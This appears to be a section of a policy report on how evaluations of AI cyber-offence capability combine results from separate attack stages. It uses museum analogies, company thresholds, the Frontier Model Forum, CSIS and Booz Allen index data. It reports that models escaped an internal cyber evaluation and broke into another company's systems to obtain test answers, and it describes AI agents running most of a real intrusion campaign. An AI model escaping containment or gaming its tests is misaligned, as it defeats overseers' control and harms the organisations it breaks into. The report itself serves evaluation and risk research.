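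A study that times each stage separately could miss the time an autonomous agent saves between stages. Suppose a museum's documents spend more time waiting in people's in-trays than being worked on. Software that passes each finished document straight to the next person would shorten the project without making any task faster.

In its November 2025 report on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and which data to take. They also had to check the model's output, which sometimes overstated findings or included credentials that did not work.

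If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, provided that each needs as much work in total as before. That increases scale, but whether each operation also finishes sooner depends on how long the agent waits for decisions. For example, a museum director might have to approve a project at five points and sign papers only once a day, in the morning. If staff working round the clock take 20 hours to prepare each set of papers, the project takes five days. If software prepares each set in two hours, the project still takes five days, because each set waits until the next morning for an approval that takes the director a few minutes.

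In one example sequence from Anthropic's report, the human steps take about 2 to 10 minutes and the agent works for roughly one to four hours. In another, the human steps take about 5 to 20 minutes and the agent works for roughly two to six hours. The reviews therefore caused little delay, but an operation can still stall if nobody is available to start a review. The campaign is good evidence that AI reduced human effort, but weaker evidence that it shortened each operation.

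Human expertise may have been the tighter limit for large operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have confined most cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change them unequally. He argues that a shortage of experts has done most to prevent cyber operations from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. Reducing this bottleneck in effort could make large operations possible even if each one took as long as before.

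### Faster and cheaper attacks in autumn 2026

By late November 2026, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, increasing the scale of their attacks and reducing their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

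The last point is compatible with RAND's finding that agents put new capabilities within reach of novices, because the baselines differ. The NCSC compared the tools with what a typical attacker could already do, while RAND's participants included people with no security experience. The same agent can increase an experienced group's throughput and give a beginner a new capability.

The rise is recent, and the evidence for it is hard to compare over time. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities being found was surging but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without total attacks rising as fast as known vulnerabilities. Organisations may also discover and report attacks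 weeks after they happen.

The NCSC's account is the most direct official evidence that AI is speeding up real attacks. But the agency gave no durations, so its account does not show whether attackers finished each operation sooner, started the next one sooner, or both. The agency also did not say which stages had become faster.

### Evidence for each part of an attack

The evidence for acceleration is strongest for finding and exploiting weaknesses, where people and agents attempted the same challenges. The best evidence on moving from the edge of a network to its interior is the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which more people got there within the time limit with an agent than without one. For most other parts of an attack, researchers have measured success, frequency of use or total time, but not the time saved.

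| Part of an attack | Evidence that AI saves time | What may still limit the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing software | Frequent use, but no measured saving | Code may not work on the real target |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Direct, from Sperisen and colleagues | Fully hardened targets |
| Working inside a network | Total times for Zero Energy, without times for each stage | Security staff who respond |
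| Avoiding detection | None, and little recent gain in success | The target's monitoring |
| Staying in a network and doing damage | Untested in Zero Energy | The target's defences |
| Decisions by the attacker's own team | Reviews lasting minutes in Anthropic's examples, but no measured saving | How soon people respond |
| Waiting for someone at the target to act | Untested | That person's schedule |

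The last two rows matter more as the technical work gets faster. If an operation needed 42.6 hours of technical work, GPT-6 Astra's median time, a one-day wait for a person would be 36 per cent of the total time. With GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the same wait would be 61 per cent.

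## How evaluations weight results from single stages

After testing an AI model on several stages of an attack, an evaluator can combine the scores by averaging them, giving some stages more weight, or using only the lowest score among the stages the attack needs. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the model on a whole attack.

Suppose a museum tests two AI agents on three jobs that every exhibition needs. Agent A completes the first two jobs 90 per cent of the time and the third 10 per cent of the time. Agent B completes each job 60 per cent of the time. The third job usually takes 60 per cent of the total effort, and the other two take 20 per cent each.

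| How the museum combines the results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63% | 60% |
| Average weighted by effort | 42% | 60% |
| Weakest job | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of completing all three, if independent | 8% | 22% |

Agent A scores higher than Agent B only on the plain average. But if the staff can do the third job themselves, Agent A is the better choice, because it completes both of the other jobs 81 per cent of the time and Agent B only 36 per cent. The right way to combine the scores therefore depends on what the user can already do.

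The museum could also let each agent attempt a whole exhibition, and would then not need to choose weights. The results could differ from 8 and 22 per cent, because an agent might recover from a failed job or carry a mistake from one job into the next.

### Bottleneck assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that AI companies use. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment looks for specific abilities that experts believe would remove a bottleneck to severe harm. A threat simulation assessment is an end-to-end evaluation that covers a large part of a harmful scenario.

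In principle, a company can use them in that order. If a new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, the company can stop there. Otherwise, it looks for a necessary ability that the model lacks, and if it finds one, it can conclude that the risk is low enough even without safeguards. If the model overcomes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the company adds safeguards as a precaution or runs a simulation.

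A bottleneck assessment judges a model by its weakest necessary stage and uses no weights, so a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a missing ability. This works only if the stage is necessary and the attacker has no other way past it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but weak at carrying them out, and another with the opposite strengths. Each might fail a bottleneck assessment, but an attacker could use both.

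The company also has to choose a pass mark. Many companies use human expert performance, assuming that a novice who stays well below it even with the model's help does not pose enough risk to matter. Simulations can improve this choice by showing which bottleneck scores are associated with success in a realistic setting.

For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model does any of five things significantly better than the available alternatives:

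- planning an attack
- discovering a way to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a system
- carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target without human help

The last item includes the other four, so averaging the five results would count some skills twice. The Forum recommends considering the results together but says researchers do not yet know which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

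### The CSIS criteria and the National Academies

CSIS recommends that evaluations report the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has, instead of a score. They should also identify the bottleneck that the model weakens and the resulting change in, for example, speed, scale or reliability. Finally, they should cover the human work and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

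CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and the outcome becomes feasible when the ladder reaches the gate. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how much damage it would do.

The list has no weights, and CSIS does not explain how to compare a gain in speed with a gain in reliability. Reporting each change separately prevents a large one from being hidden by an average, but a company still has to make a single decision about release. The constraints that remain are especially relevant to elapsed time because they include any waiting that AI cannot shorten, though an evaluator would still need to know how long each wait lasts.

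*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the National Academies, which advise the US on science and engineering, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber abilities. It predicts that AI will compress reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and social engineering into fewer steps and less time. Defensive work such as checking alerts and coordinating a response is harder to compress. The consultation makes no formal recommendations. Its account of these stages also does not quantify the time AI saves at each, so an evaluator could not derive weights from it.

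### What crosses a laboratory's threshold

Many AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum has compiled its members' thresholds for cyber risk, although several companies have since revised their policies. If a company has more than one threshold, the table gives only those most relevant to single stages.

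| Company | What crosses the threshold | Can one part of an attack be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enabling a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Yes |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes, for example by finding new ways to exploit software |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Not specified |
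| Meta | Compromising a well-protected corporate network end to end, or exploiting critical new vulnerabilities before defenders can patch them | Yes |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningful help for people with low to medium skill in creating and conducting highly disruptive attacks | Yes, if it helps them enough |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Yes |

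None of these definitions gives a stage a numerical weight, and the Forum acknowledges that companies must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Only Meta's definition compares the attacker's speed with the defender's, but for vulnerabilities rather than a whole attack.

Under most of these definitions, a model can cross the threshold with one strong ability, but a bottleneck assessment can rule out danger because a single ability is missing. A model that was excellent at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but poor at everything else could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and still look safe in a bottleneck assessment of a whole attack.

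The companies' more recent documents also rely on judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that combine an analysis of the model's capabilities with a decision about whether the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar language. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of the same name, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no threshold for offensive cyber abilities, even though these abilities drove more of the changes in the company's report than anything else.

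OpenAI's classification of its model Astra shows how heavily an evaluation can weight one stage of an attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High". By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, if it has suitable tools and access.

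This explanation matches only one of the two ways to reach "Critical". The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The decision mattered in practice because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as before release. It came three months before AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed the Zero Energy test.

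These definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### An index with equal weights

The US consultancy Booz Allen (2026) publishes explicit weights for its Cyber Weapon Index, which is the plain average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in software, and the other measures how far it gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a test network. Finding vulnerabilities therefore counts for half of the index, and the seven stages share the other half.

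Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents the first results for 18 models. The last two columns below show the index recalculated for four of these models, with three-quarters of the weight on one of the two scores.

| Model | Vulnerability score | Intrusion score | Furthest stage | Index | Three-quarters on vulnerabilities | Three-quarters on intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
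| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 | 77 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 | 29 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 | 38 | 38 |

The choice of weights matters most for models with uneven abilities. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 have the same index, but Muse Spark reached the attack's objective and Kimi K3 was much better at finding vulnerabilities, so either could rank higher with different weights. Claude Mythos ranks first under any weights because it has the highest score on both measures.

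A low intrusion score can also mean that a model refused to attack. In the October 2026 update, Booz Allen reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack requests when the testers had no special authorisation. It also reports that models that refuse attacks still help find vulnerabilities. Booz Allen marks the models that refused. For these models, averaging the two scores mixes what a model can do with what its developer allows.

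### Five bases for weights

An evaluator could weight stages equally, or by how common they are in real attacks, how much effort they take, how much they contribute to modelled risk, or how much they affect elapsed time.

| Basis | Question it answers | Data it needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | How well does the model do across this list of tests? | The scores alone | When the list covers some skills more thoroughly than others |
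| Prevalence | How much does the model help with what attackers commonly do? | Records of a representative set of attacks | When a common activity is already easy |
| Effort | How much labour or money would an attack save? | The cost of each stage and the fraction AI removes | When waiting or rare expertise is the real limit |
| Modelled risk | Which improvements add most to expected harm? | Probabilities, numbers of attempts and damage, with and without AI | When the estimates are poor or come from a different kind of attack |
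| Elapsed time | Would the attack finish sooner? | Durations, dependencies and waits | When the weights stay fixed while other stages speed up |

Different methods can give the same stage very different weights. Preparing malicious software is one of the kill chain's seven stages, so equal weights would give it 14 per cent. It accounted for 36 per cent of the average attack's cost in Google DeepMind's survey. In Anthropic's study of banned users, 69 per cent of the accounts sought help with developing capabilities, mostly malware. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the tactic closest to this stage always succeeds, so it gets no share of the increase in the probability of success. Nobody has published a measurement of how much sooner a whole attack finishes when AI speeds up this stage.

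Equal weights need no extra data, but their effect depends on how the evaluator built the test. If the evaluator doubles the number of puzzles about one skill just to measure it more precisely, that skill's influence on a plain average over all the puzzles also roughly doubles.

Prevalence can mean how many attacks include a stage or how many attackers use AI for it. If stages are weighted by how many attacks include them, a stage that every attack includes would get a high weight even if attackers rarely find it difficult. If the weights reflect current use of AI, a stage where today's models are useless gets almost no weight. An evaluator could then overlook the stage where a better model would make the most difference.

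Effort weights suit questions about cost, but they can hide a stage that needs only a little work from a rare specialist.

Modelled risk is the most relevant basis for a release decision because it accounts for how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but it also requires the most estimates. The weights for one kind of attacker may be wrong for another, as SaferAI's varying results for initial access suggest.

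No fixed set of weights can represent elapsed time when stages run in parallel. Speeding up one stage may save no time until another stage also speeds up, so the correct weight for a stage could be zero for one model but not for another. To find the time saved, an evaluator would have to recalculate the length of the whole attack for each combination of improvements. Few published tests record the start times, finish times and waits needed for this calculation.

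### Stage tests and end-to-end tests

The main argument for testing single stages is that evaluators can get a warning before a model can carry out a whole attack. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed starting from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Evaluators would then design cheaper tests of the abilities a model needs to pass it. A model that does badly on one of these would probably fail the limit eval too, so the company may not need to run it.

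Gemini 3 Pro's results show how such a warning might work. In November 2025, the model solved nearly all of Google DeepMind's hard single-bottleneck challenges but none of its simulated attacks. The simulated attacks alone would have suggested little danger. Five months later, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The models and tests were different, so the gap does not measure how much warning stage tests give, but the order of events is what supporters of stage tests would expect.

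Booz Allen argues that models can be dangerous before they can complete an attack. In its August tests, only Claude Mythos broke in without credentials and took full control of the network, but about two-thirds of the models reliably gained initial access. A skilled person or better software around the model could continue the attack from there. Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than initial access by itself, but Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when testers connected it to a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and feedback.

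Stage results also show defenders where to act. CSIS recommends safeguards aimed at the specific barrier that AI is weakening, and a single pass-or-fail result for a whole attack would not identify that barrier.

The case for end-to-end tests is that a model also has to connect the stages, adapt to what it finds and recover from mistakes. Suppose a process has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time. If any failure ends the process, the model completes it 36 per cent of the time. If the model notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same odds, it completes the process 95 per cent of the time. Tests of single steps would give the same score in both cases.

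End-to-end tests also don't require evaluators to guess which stages are bottlenecks. If experts overlook an important ability when they assess bottlenecks, the model may look safer than it is. An end-to-end test can reveal the danger even if nobody predicted which ability would cause it.

Stage scores also depend heavily on how hard the test is. In Booz Allen's tests, models from many developers scored close to the maximum at finding a vulnerability the testers had planted in a small program. But only Anthropic's leading models identified a real vulnerability in a large software library, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. An evaluator who used only the small program would have missed this difference, however much weight they gave the stage.

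Easy tests also stop working as warnings once every leading model passes them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told the US Congress in June that Mythos had completed every task in the Cybench benchmark, although Anterola and colleagues put the best result at about 93 per cent. Meserole recommends that evaluators write harder tests, but they would have to keep doing so as models improve.

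In an end-to-end test, a model that fails at the last step gets the same result as one that fails at the first, unless the evaluator also records progress. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a failure may result from the test's design or from having too few participants. It also notes that simulations can make the task easier by giving participants a clear goal and equipment that a real attacker would have to find. End-to-end tests are so expensive that companies may be able to run them only occasionally.

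Many simulated networks, including Zero Energy, also leave out defenders who respond. Stage tests usually leave them out too, so this omission doesn't give stage tests an advantage.

More realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. CSIS concludes from recent containment failures that tests should not perfectly reproduce the most sensitive real systems.

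Booz Allen's intrusion score records how far a model gets through a whole attack, which combines some of the advantages of both kinds of test. But a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later stages, so its ability at them is unknown. Booz Allen partly avoids this problem by repeating the test with login credentials already supplied.

Stage tests can still rule out danger from weaker models with little effort, provided that the stage those models fail is necessary to the attack. They offer less reassurance about the leading models. By late October 2026, Booz Allen had counted three models that had reached what it calls "the autonomous frontier capability", including Claude Opus 5, which took full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without credentials.

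### Why fixed weights go out of date

When AI automates a stage, the other stages limit overall success. If Agent A in the museum example learned to complete the third job every time, its chance of completing all three would rise from 8 to 81 per cent. Any further improvement would have to come from the first two jobs, which had looked almost solved. Weights concentrated on the third job would then be out of date, because that job could not improve further.

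A similar change can happen within an index, even if the formula stays the same. Booz Allen's highest intrusion score for a Chinese model rose from 47 in August to 70 in late October. If all the leading models scored close to the maximum on intrusion, that half of the index would add about the same amount to each model's total. Their ranking would then depend almost entirely on the vulnerability score, even though its nominal weight would still be one half.

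Scores can become outdated even if no new model is released. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people find better prompts and tools after a release, and it suggests that companies treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

The appropriate weights also depend on the attacker. A novice may need AI to supply almost every skill, while an expert group may need it only to do routine work faster. Microsoft's "Critical" level covers both kinds of attacker. A model can reach it by helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or by enabling a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets.

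Most company thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they rarely address the most skilled and best-funded groups, which may gain less from AI but could do the most harm. It also does not settle how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one group.

The right weights also depend on the target. Meserole argues that some small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare have weak defences, but that skilled attackers may not have considered them worth the effort. If so, the attacker's labour was the main limit, and effort would be a good basis for weights. Against a hardened network, finding an unknown vulnerability or avoiding detection may limit the attacker much more than labour does, and weights based on effort could miss this.

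In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose replacing fixed weights with Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on others. A strong result at one stage could then raise the estimated risk a lot for one attacker and hardly at all for another. But Bayesian networks require more data. A weighted average of three results needs three weights, whereas an event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions can need eight probabilities, one for each combination.
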